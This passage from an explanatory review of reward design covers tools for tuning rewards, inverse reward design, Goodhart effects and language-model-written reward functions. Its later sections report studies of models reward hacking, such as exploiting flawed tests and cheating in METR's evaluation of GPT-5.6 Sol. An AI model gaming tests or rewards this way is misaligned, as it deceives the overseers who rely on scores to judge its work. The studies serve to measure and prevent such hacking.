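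The test favoured the score. The researchers derived the "expert" ranking from the success measure and then used the same measure to judge the choices. In all but one of the pairs, agents trained with one reward avoided hunger for about 30 to 52 of 200 steps, while agents trained with the other avoided it for only one or two. The results show that people struggle to spot even a very bad reward from its numbers and will follow a good score if given one. Choosing between two finished rewards is also much easier than writing one.

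### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the score on a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, this time to get the craft to land on a marked pad. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye, and participants saw 15 of these comparisons. After each change of weights, all participants saw the return of both clips in every pair, and six of them also saw the alignment score.

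The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward. On average, agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The individual results are more informative than these averages:

| Saw the score while tuning | Final score | Landings on the pad | Changes of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
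| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |

The 20% in the group without the score comes from one person's reward. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the score makes people worse. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, so the evidence is promising but fragile. The score group reported a clearly lower workload (2.8 compared with 4.1), even though the score only summarised returns much like those already on everyone's screen.

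The table also shows that the score only loosely predicts the final behaviour. A reward that scored 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while one that scored 0.62 always did. The learning algorithm may have caused some of the failures. The reward that scored 0.73 was given only for a safe landing, which makes it hard for an agent to discover what to do. As with the football agent, a scripted run would help to tell a bad reward from a failed algorithm. The score can't do this because it involves no training.

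### Learning the weights from the score

Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so tuning was laborious either way. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise the score directly. The score itself can't guide gradient-based training, because a small change to a weight usually leaves the order of every pair as it was. They replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC, the average over all pairs of

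y × tanh(α(G1 − G2)).

G1 and G2 are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When α is very large, each pair contributes almost exactly 1 or −1, which gives the original score if there are no ties.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley-Terry training mainly in how it handles pairs that the model gets badly wrong. Suppose the model gives the rejected trajectory a return 5 higher than the preferred one. With α = 1, Bradley-Terry training pushes the gap toward the person's choice with a strength of 0.99, compared with 0.0002 for Soft-TAC. If the model is wrong by only 0.5, the strengths are 0.62 for Bradley-Terry and 0.79 for Soft-TAC. Soft-TAC therefore largely ignores choices that strongly contradict the model, which helps if those choices were mistakes.

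In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for Bradley-Terry training, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The results for two simulated robots were also statistically inconclusive. In Hopper, agents trained with either method earned about 1,000, while those trained on the true reward earned 2,540.

The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers generated 1,429 comparisons from lap times, and the program had to learn from them how heavily to reward progress along the track. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and an average best lap of 270.7 seconds, while Bradley-Terry training produced a weight of 0.5 and an average best lap of 277.7 seconds. Under Bradley-Terry training, a minority of pairs that the model couldn't fit had held the weight down. In races against other cars, the researchers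 used 118 comparisons to teach an aggressive style and a timid one. For the aggressive style, Soft-TAC put a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and almost no penalty on collisions. For the timid style, it put no weight on overtaking and a penalty of 2.4 on collisions. A designer can read these weights to see which behavior the agent will be rewarded for.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong labels don't change the best Soft-TAC reward if each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof assumes that some available reward fits all the correct labels and that α grows without limit, whereas the experiments used α = 1. A strong contradiction between a label and the reward model can also mean that the model is wrong. If a football reward model already values touching the ball far above scoring, Soft-TAC may hardly change it even when a designer keeps choosing the clips with goals.

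## Testing a reward against unforeseen situations and stronger optimisers

A display can show only the situations someone has simulated and the behaviour one optimiser found. In Hungry-Thirsty, designers who had overfitted a reward to one layout or algorithm could have discovered the problem by testing the reward with the others. But designers can't test a reward in situations they haven't thought of, or with a future optimiser that finds behaviour today's optimiser misses.

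### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava because she never considered it, so the robot drives straight through.

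Inverse reward design makes the robot more careful in such cases. A program treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and takes into account the situations the engineer had in mind when she wrote it. Let V(w, r) be the score, under a candidate intended reward w, of the behaviour that a written reward r produces in the training situations. A designer who wants w will probably write an r with a high V(w, r), so the method assumes that

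P(r | w) = exp(βV(w, r)) / Σ exp(βV(w, r′)),

where the sum covers every reward r′ the designer might have written. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with β now describing how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate after the program has seen the written reward:

P(w | r) ∝ P(w) × exp(βV(w, r)) / Σ exp(βV(w, r′)).

P(w) is the candidate's probability beforehand.

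Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one of four steps over grass and one of six steps on dirt, and every step costs 1. The designer could have written a reward for either route, and wrote the one that sends the robot along the dirt. With β = 1, two candidates for the intended reward compare as follows:

| Candidate intended reward | Score of the grass route | Score of the dirt route | Probability of writing the dirt-route reward |
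|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 1 extra per step | −8 | −6 | 0.88 |
| Grass costs nothing extra | −4 | −6 | 0.12 |

The dirt route scores −6 under both candidates, so its score alone doesn't distinguish them. Comparing it with the other route does, because a designer who didn't mind grass would probably have chosen that shorter route. If the two candidates were equally probable beforehand, the one that penalises grass now has a probability of 0.88.

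Another candidate subtracts 1 extra for grass and 20 for lava. The training map has no lava, so the routes still score −8 and −6, and the formula still gives 0.88. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about whether the designer minds lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates need not come from the same set as the rewards the designer could have written. A program can therefore include a candidate with a lava penalty even if the designer had no way of writing one.

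### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Suppose the robot then has to cross a map with lava. The direct route takes three steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes seven, all on dirt. Without a lava penalty, the routes score −3 and −7, so a robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. With the penalty, they score −23 and −7, so it takes the detour.

If the penalty has a 10% probability, crossing the lava scores −5 on average and going round scores −7, so a robot that maximises the average still crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot maximise its score under the worst plausible reward. In that case crossing scores −23 and going round still scores −7, so the robot goes round.

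Adding a constant to all of one candidate's scores normally makes no difference, but it can change the route this kind of planning chooses. Adding 100 to the lava-penalty candidate's scores makes them 77 and 93, so the same route still scores higher under that candidate. However, the worst scores for the two routes are then −3 and −7, and the robot crosses the lava. The program therefore has to measure all the candidates from a common reference point. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got the best results by using the average behaviour on the training map, though they expect the right choice to depend on the problem.

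In the tests, lava covered 5% of the new maps. The robot reliably avoided it when the reward had a component for each type of terrain, including lava. It did about as well when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no component for lava. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

The same caution makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar square that holds a pot of gold. The method also can't be expected to work if no candidate resembles the intended reward. The tests involved no human designers; the researchers either fixed the written reward or had a program pick it at random. The formula assumes that designers make unsystematic mistakes, but many practitioners in the Hungry-Thirsty study made the same mistake of judging each state on its own.

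### A separate reward for each grid world

A designer who tunes one reward for several maps often fixes the behaviour on one and breaks it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each map and have a program combine them. If the designer writes each of the rewards r1, …, rN with only its own map in mind, the formula becomes

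P(w | r1, …, rN) ∝ P(w) × P(r1 | w) × … × P(rN | w).

A reward for a map of grass and gravel gives evidence about how the two terrains compare, and one for a map of gravel and sand adds evidence about sand. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible rewards.

Thirty people recruited online tried both separate and joint design on five grid worlds, using sliders to set the weights. Ratner and colleagues tested the results on 100 new grids and measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible intended reward. Separate design took less time (p = 0.04) and led to lower regret (p < 0.01). The average rating for speed and ease of use was 5.49 for separate design and 2.35 for joint design.

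The paper's main results are 51.4% less time, 69.8% less regret and an 84.6% higher ease rating, averaged across the grid worlds and a second study. In the second study, 60 people tuned four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase.

In the grid-world study, everyone designed the separate rewards first. Practice should have helped them with joint design, although tiredness could have hurt. The robot-arm study varied the order and found the same advantages for separate design, so order probably doesn't explain the result. Applying inverse reward design to the jointly designed rewards lowered regret, but not to the level of separate design, so the inference method doesn't fully explain the result either.

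In further studies, separate design had the clearest advantage over joint design when each grid contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types, the trade-off was easy either way, and with all five, a designer had to think about every weight on every grid, just as in joint design. Separate design led to lower regret with three, five, seven or nine grids, but it saved significant time only with five grids.

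The screen showed participants the path they were supposed to produce, so they didn't have to decide what good behaviour looked like. The study is therefore strong evidence that people can tune weights toward a known answer more easily when they work on one map at a time, but it doesn't test whether they would notice a bad path on their own. The researchers also chose the five grids, and the method doesn't help a designer who leaves out the map that would expose a flaw in the reward.

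### Searching for situations where plausible rewards disagree

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a program chooses the situations. The designer writes a reward that works in the situations seen so far, and the program uses inverse reward design to infer which intended rewards are still plausible. It then proposes the new situation expected to reveal most about the intended reward. The designer revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

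The program measures its uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log2 p, where each p is the probability of one candidate. The value of proposing a situation M is

gain(M) = H now − expected H after the designer has written a reward for M.

Suppose two candidate rewards are equally probable, one with the lava penalty and one without, so the entropy is 1 bit. A map without lava has a gain of 0 because the designer's answer would be the same under both candidates. On the map where the direct route crosses lava, the candidates favour different routes. With β = 1, the expected gain is about 0.93 bits, so the program proposes this map. The program needs no prior information that lava is dangerous, as long as plausible rewards assign it different values.

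He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six components, such as speed and distance from obstacles. To choose one proposal, the program compares 64 situations using 500 plausible rewards, which means planning 32,000 drives. The designer therefore has to wait about four minutes after each revision.

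With simulated designers, this method reduced regret more than proposing random situations or the most crowded ones (p < 0.05). Earlier versions of a reward have often dealt with crowded roads already, though these seem the obvious place to find trouble. In one of the revealing cases, the car crashed on a nearly empty road.

### Fourteen experts and seven rules

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the driving style they preferred. The experts had ten minutes to get to know the components, followed by four rounds of design with each of the three ways of choosing situations. Nobody knew the experts' intended rewards, so the researchers counted how often the resulting cars broke seven rules:

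| Rule | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|
| Overspeed | Driving above the maximum speed |
| Underspeed | Driving below the minimum speed, for example backing up |
| Comfort | Accelerating or steering too hard |
| Collision | Hitting another car |
| Obstacle | Hitting a traffic cone |
| Off track | Leaving the road |
| Wrong lane | Entering the wrong lane while merging |

Rewards designed with the program's proposals led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the car's behaviour worse in the situations the program proposed than in the crowded ones, which suggests that the proposals exposed weaknesses. He and Dragan report no significance test for the expert study, so it is weaker evidence than the simulation.

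In the proposed situations that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules, though in three of the examples it narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating doesn't break any of the rules either. People watching the drives noticed faults that seven carefully chosen formulas did not detect, which is a good argument for showing behaviour to a person instead of only counting violations.

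The method can still miss unforeseen situations. Its test roads differed from the development roads only in where the cars and cones started, so the tests could not include a pedestrian stepping into the road. He and Dragan say that the method works best when the development set includes everything the car will meet. The method also considers only rewards built from the available components. If every plausible reward gives the same bad manoeuvre a high score, the program cannot detect the problem by comparing them. Designers can add a component between rounds, but only if they realise that one is missing.

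### Better optimisers and worse behaviour

A reward can also fail in a familiar situation when the optimiser improves, as it did on the slippery floor once value iteration had run for enough sweeps.

A proxy reward usually correlates somewhat with the intended one, so optimising it helps at first. Beyond a certain point the correlation breaks down, and more optimisation makes the intended result worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of rewards.

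Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out an early systematic test. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained neural networks of different sizes on each, with the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. They then checked how the intended reward changed as the networks grew:

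| Environment | How the proxy differed from the intended reward | Did the intended reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
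| COVID policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID policy | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the traffic example that rewards average velocity, the program controls a car that has to join a highway. With smaller networks, the car merges and slows the other cars slightly, while with larger networks it waits on the ramp so that the highway traffic never has to slow down.

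Made-up numbers show how a car can increase a proxy reward based on average speed by not merging onto a highway. Suppose nine cars are on the highway. If a tenth merges, all ten drive at 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp instead, its passenger never gets to work, but the other nine cars drive at 30 and the average over all ten rises to 27.

Pan and colleagues also gave agents more training, finer control over their actions or better information, and found that the intended reward tended to fall in each case. In Riverraid, more training reduced it under the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, even though the table lists that proxy as harmless. A designer who had checked only the effect of network size would have missed this problem.

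The count of five failures depends on which reward the researchers chose as the intended one. In the glucose example, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a doctor might well prefer the larger network. The traffic results don't have this ambiguity, since few people would want a car to wait on the ramp indefinitely.

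### Why early checks can be reassuring

Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the proxy and intended rewards in most of their environments, even where reward hacking occurred, and the correlation was higher early in training than at the end. A designer who compares the two rewards on runs from a weak agent may therefore conclude that the proxy is fine. Similarly, the trajectory alignment coefficient could give false reassurance if all the ranked trajectories come from partly trained agents, because they may not include the behaviour a stronger agent will find.

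The abrupt changes make it risky to extrapolate from a series of smaller agents. Pan and colleagues looked for other warning signs, using detectors that compared the actions of each new policy with those of a trusted one. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%, the best result on any problem was 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five problems. These percentages are rough because there were only 10 to 23 policies for each problem.

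MDPvis's comparison mode gives a designer similar information. A difference between two policies can mean that the new one is exploiting the reward or that it is better, so someone still has to look at what the agent does.

### Reward hacking in language-model training

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a comparable experiment on language models. Researchers trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward model they had deliberately altered to give a bonus of half a standard deviation to any answer containing a particular word. Over 100 training steps, the share of answers with that word rose almost to the maximum. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering exploited the bonus sooner, but those that didn't ended up exploiting it to nearly the same extent.

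*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a number puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. An imperfect automatic test supplied the training reward, and a separate calculation, not used in training, checked whether the answer was right. Wrong answers that passed the test counted as hacks.

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack, while the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then trained the models that hadn't hacked to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks. Most of the larger models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and one reached a rate of 96%. One 8-billion-parameter model stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

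The result shows that a flawed reward doesn't always lead to reward hacking, and that the outcome can depend on what a model learned beforehand. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions, varying only the share of hacks. Hacking started later with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%. Two of the models also ended up hacking less often with the 5% share, while the third reached a hacking rate of about 80% regardless of the share.

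In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs. They based the reward on an incomplete set of tests with three planted weaknesses and used a complete set to measure the intended result. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The share of hacks rose to about 0.65.

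The rise and fall on the complete tests match what Pan and colleagues found when they trained much smaller networks for longer. The experiment doesn't show how often hacking would occur with ordinary tests, because the researchers had built in weaknesses for the models to find. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related existing models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and links reinforcement learning after initial training with substantially higher rates of hacking.

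### Stronger models that hack less

Other comparisons of finished models suggest the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between a coding model's results on tests it can see and on tests it can't. The gap was smaller for more capable models, although even the strongest had one. In *EvilGenie* (2025), more capable Anthropic reasoning models also hacked less often, but hacking rates across all the models showed no significant trend over time.

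Task difficulty may explain part of the conflict. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the five models tested hacked more often as tasks got harder. A model gains little by cheating on a problem it can solve properly. Better models may therefore hack less on a fixed set of tasks, then hack more again when given harder ones. *EvilGenie* raises the same possibility and can't rule it out.

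These comparisons test models that different companies trained in different ways, so a stronger model may also have had better rewards or more safety training. In the training experiments, Pan and colleagues kept each flawed reward the same and changed the size of the network, and Beigi and colleagues followed a model as it trained on one flawed reward. Their results are more relevant to a designer who plans to train a larger agent on an existing reward, or to train an agent for longer. *SpecBench* and *EvilGenie* are still a good reason not to assume that reward hacking always grows with capability.

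### One model with three time horizons

Cheating can also distort the measurement of a finished model. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. It counted a model as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies the task had ruled out.

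| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates describe the same model, but the largest is at least 24 times the smallest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

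The example concerns evaluation, not training, so it doesn't show that a misspecified reward caused the cheating or that training on these tasks would have increased it. But a designer who selects policies by an automatic score faces the same problem, because they can't tell from the score whether the agent did the task.

### What an interactive display could have shown beforehand

If the reward in the lava example had a weight for lava, the engineer could have used a tool like MDPvis to discover that her tests didn't cover it. She could have changed the weight from −100 to 100, re-optimised each time, and seen the same behaviour on maps of dirt and grass. When changing a weight has no effect on anything on screen, the tests have not checked that weight. If the reward had no component for lava, she would have needed either a person to suggest lava or a program to generate unfamiliar terrain.

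The near misses in He and Dragan's study were easy to see once the right road was on screen, but a designer with only a display would have had to find that road among 274,000 possibilities. A useful tool would therefore search for disagreement and show the resulting drives, and perhaps let the designer keep working during the four-minute wait.

Watching small networks would not have revealed the problem with the traffic reward, because they let the car merge. The designer could have written a short script that holds the car on the ramp, scored it with the proxy, and found that it beat merging. This needs no training, but the designer has to think of stopping the car. More generally, the designer could plot the proxy against other quantities that the simulator records, such as the longest time any car spends waiting, and open the runs that do well on one and badly on the other. The stopped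 car would stand out if the sample included such a run. Random behaviour might produce one, but a search for high proxy scores and long waits would be more likely to find it.

In the number puzzle, the hacks were already in the solutions the models learned to imitate. A person who read 50 of these solutions at random would have had about a 55% chance of seeing no hacks. A chart of test results against correct answers would have shown every hack before training began, because correct answers to this puzzle are easy to check.

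For the coding models, a chart of both pass rates would have shown the gap between them growing during training. Beigi and colleagues also found an earlier sign. At each stage, they showed the model a program and asked whether it was correct and whether the tests would accept it. The answers helped to predict later hacking while the rate of visible hacking was still low. Hacking fell when the researchers switched to the complete tests but returned quickly once they restored the flawed ones, so a display of behaviour alone would have wrongly suggested that the switch had fixed the model.

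Charts like these need a second source of information, such as the complete tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out conditions under which correct and hacked answers cannot be told apart using the information available during training. Under those conditions, no chart of that information can separate them, so the designer has to add a stricter test or have an expert independently check some of the answers.

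## Reward functions written by language models, and visual tools for language-model training

The practitioners in the Hungry-Thirsty study tried about four rewards in an hour. A language model can draft sixteen at once, as working code, and then revise the best one based on how the trained agents performed. Writing rewards this way takes much less effort, but something still has to decide which agent behaved well.

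### The cycle of drafting, training and revising

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for most later systems. Their program gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. The program trains a policy on each one and measures the result with a separate task score, such as the success rate.
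3. It keeps the reward with the best score and records how each of its components changed during training.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward and those records, and writes 16 new versions.

Five rounds make one search. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, which meant training 400 policies.

The component records help GPT-4 decide what to change. If a component's value hardly changes during training, for instance, the agent may be unable to affect it, or its scale may be wrong. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the task score, results on one set of tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

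Ma and colleagues report that the generated rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because the generated rewards did at least as well as the experts' on 24 tasks, which is 83%.

Eureka's standard version also needs a task score. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, object that anyone who can write a good score could arguably write a good reward as easily. This objection is serious for driving or walking, because nobody has a formula for doing these well. It is weaker for tasks where success is easy to test but hard to reach by chance. For example, it is easy to write a test for whether one block is on top of another, but a robot that moves at random would almost never pass it, so a generated reward that guides the robot there is useful.

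### A penalty that shrinks as the object spins faster

Generated rewards are ordinary code, so a designer can read them. Ma and colleagues print one for a robot hand that has to turn an object, and present its last component as an example of how GPT-4 can improve a reward. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
if spin > 0.5:
    penalty = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5))
else:
    penalty = 0

reward = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * penalty
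```

The code looks like a speed limit, with a threshold, a component called "penalty" and a minus sign in front of it. But the exponential falls as the spin increases:

| Spin | Penalty as written | Amount subtracted | Amount subtracted with 1 − exp(…) instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.121 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.184 |
| 2.0 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.200 |

An agent that is slightly over the limit can avoid nearly all the penalty by spinning the object faster. The fix in the last column makes the penalty grow with speed.

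A chart of the penalty during training would probably not reveal the mistake, because the curve falls toward zero whether the agent slows down or speeds up. A video would show the fast spin, but the viewer would have to know how fast is too fast. The best check is to plot the penalty against the quantity it is supposed to limit, which doesn't require training an agent. The search may well keep the faulty line, since it selects rewards by the task score and not by whether each component does what its name suggests.

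### People as judges of the trained agents

REvolve replaces the task score with human judgement. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in each of seven generations. People compare 30-to-40-second videos of the resulting agents and tick boxes to say what was good or needs work. To produce the next generation, GPT-4 either changes one component of a reward function or combines components from two. The program favours reward functions whose agents people liked, and adds the ticked comments to the prompt.

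The program turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Standard Elo ratings follow the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Every agent starts with a rating of 1500.

Evaluators who had not taken part in the search then compared the best agents. In driving, REvolve's agent reached an Elo score of 1575, compared with 1499 for Eureka's agent, 1397 for an agent trained on an expert's reward and 1586 for a human driver. On the usual Elo scale, the 178-point gap between REvolve and the expert's reward corresponds to REvolve winning about 74% of comparisons. Eureka also received human feedback in this test, and both systems did better with it than with automatic feedback.

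Hazra and colleagues then used the winning driving reward to train new agents in heavier traffic. On a hand-written score, REvolve's agent got 0.68 and the human driver got 0.75. But the agent lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human completed all of them, so the score would have misled a designer about how well the car drove. The researchers suspect that the agent's vision sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, in which case the reward may not be at fault.

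Ten people each judged 20 pairs of videos per generation, for a total of 1,400 pairs over seven generations. Training the driving agents took about 50 hours per generation on 16 powerful processors, so a full seven-generation search takes about two weeks.

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) needs much less human feedback. In each of five rounds, a person watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the reward functions that produced those two videos, records of their components, and a list of the changes between earlier winners. Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons and picking the worst of the other five takes four, so the five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

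Yu and colleagues report that this reduces human effort at least 30 times compared with learning a reward model from preferences. The table shows where the saving comes from. Each entry is the best of several runs, and higher is better:

| Task | Reward model, 15,000 simulated comparisons | Language model without feedback | ICPL with real people | ICPL with simulated choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
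| Quadcopter | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 11.14 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 8.39 | 9.23 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 10.74 | 13.23 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 24.13 | 25.03 |

The language model outperformed the reward models even without feedback, so most of its advantage comes from its existing ability to write rewards, and a smaller part from people's choices. The size of that smaller part is uncertain because the runs with real people used GPT-4o, while those without feedback appear to have used an older version of GPT-4. The newer model may account for some of the gain.

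Tasks whose goals are hard to write as a formula give better evidence of what human feedback adds. The researchers asked for a humanoid that jumps like a real person. Most of the generated agents lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy any test of height. In the first round, a volunteer chose an agent that tried to use both legs but never left the ground, a promising attempt that a height score would have rejected. Later agents bent both knees, leaned forward and jumped. Of 20 new raters, 17 preferred the final agent to the best one produced without feedback. They all compared the same two videos, so the result doesn't show how reliably the method works.

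Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because viewers couldn't tell from video whether it was obeying. Participants also had to wait several hours between rounds while the new agents trained.

### Searching a tree of rewards

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, take people out of the cycle and try to make better use of past attempts. Eureka builds on one winner at a time and discards the other rewards. RF-Agent keeps every reward in a tree, where each branch is a revision of the reward above it. The language model first writes a short explanation of its design, then the code. It can revise a reward in five ways:

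- add, remove or restructure components
- change the weights
- borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree
- reason about the series of revisions that led to this reward
- write something deliberately different from the existing rewards.

To decide which branch to extend, the program starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the reward with the highest value of

(Q − Qmin)/(Qmax − Qmin) + λ × [√(2 log(Nparent + 1)/N) + v].

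Q reflects the best task scores found at that reward or below it in the search tree, N is the number of times the search has visited that reward, and v is the language model's rating of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The square-root term is larger for branches the search has rarely tried. Suppose one branch has a scaled score of 0.9 after six visits, another has 0.5 after one visit, and the language model rates them equally. When λ is 0.5, the first two terms add up to 1.32 for the first branch and 1.52 for the second, so the program explores the second. When λ has fallen to 0.1, the totals are 0.98 and 0.70, and the program returns to the first.

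With GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 on seven robot tasks, compared with 2.00 for Eureka and 2.03 for an automatic version of REvolve. Scores are normalised so that using the task score directly as the reward gets 0 and the human-written reward gets 1. The cabinet-opening task dominates these averages. Before normalisation, the human-written reward scored only 0.11 on it and the task-score reward 0.04, so dividing by this small difference turns RF-Agent's 0.79 into about 10.7. Without that task, RF-Agent has a much smaller lead, averaging about 1.34 compared with 1.19 for Eureka and 1.11 for REvolve. Its lead is larger with the weaker GPT-4o mini, which suggests that a careful search matters more when the model writes worse rewards.

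### Fourteen methods in one format

Studies like these use different language models, tasks and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents BIRD, a benchmark that describes each method as a short file of settings. A setting might specify what feedback the language model gets or how the program picks a winner. Methods that share a setting run the same code for it, which prevents small programming differences from affecting the comparison.

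BIRD covers 14 published methods, beginning with an exhaustive search over rewards from 2009. The researchers compared six of them:

| Method | How it ranks rewards | Past attempts in the prompt | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Task measure | Last round | The best reward |
| REvolve, automatic version | Task measure | Stored rewards | Several populations |
| RF-Agent | Task measure | Up to four earlier rewards on the same branch | A branch of the tree |
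| R* | Task measure | Last round | The best reward, with refitted numbers |
| CARD | No ranking | The whole dialogue | The latest reward |
| RDA | A vision-language model's rating of video frames | Four turns | The best reward |

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each method except CARD, which trains only one policy per round, tried eight rewards in each of five rounds, with the same learning algorithm and training budget on any given task. The 21 tasks covered robot arms, simple moving bodies, assistance for patients and humanoid robots.

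REvolve was the strongest of the six overall, and only RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. None of the others, including RF-Agent, was consistently better than the rest. BIRD allowed 40 rewards per search, while Gao and colleagues allowed 80 on some tasks and 512 on others, so this doesn't refute their results. A tree search may need more attempts before it helps, and a stronger language model may benefit less from it. BIRD's comparison is more relevant to a designer with a limited budget and a current model.

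The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD. Four clearly helped:

- evaluating the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, not the final version
- summarising the feedback
- judging rewards by task success
- showing the language model a history of four turns.

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, we would still expect about one to look clearly helpful by chance. Four did, which is more than chance would explain, though one of them might be a false positive. Showing the language model a longer dialogue history had no clear benefit, and neither did feedback on individual components, although that feedback had seemed very important in Eureka's own tests. Its value may depend on the language model or the task.

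Starting from RDA, the researchers then tried 24 combinations of settings on four robot-arm tasks. The result, ERA-U, never uses the benchmark's score. Its language model writes an explanation before the code, as in RF-Agent, and its judge receives the simulator's state variables as well as the video frames. A second version, ERA-S, ranks rewards by the benchmark's own reward or success signal. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks, and also when the researchers excluded the tasks they had used for development. ERA-S was clearly better than REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly better than RDA. However, no other method received comparable tuning, so Eureka or RF-Agent might have improved as much with it.

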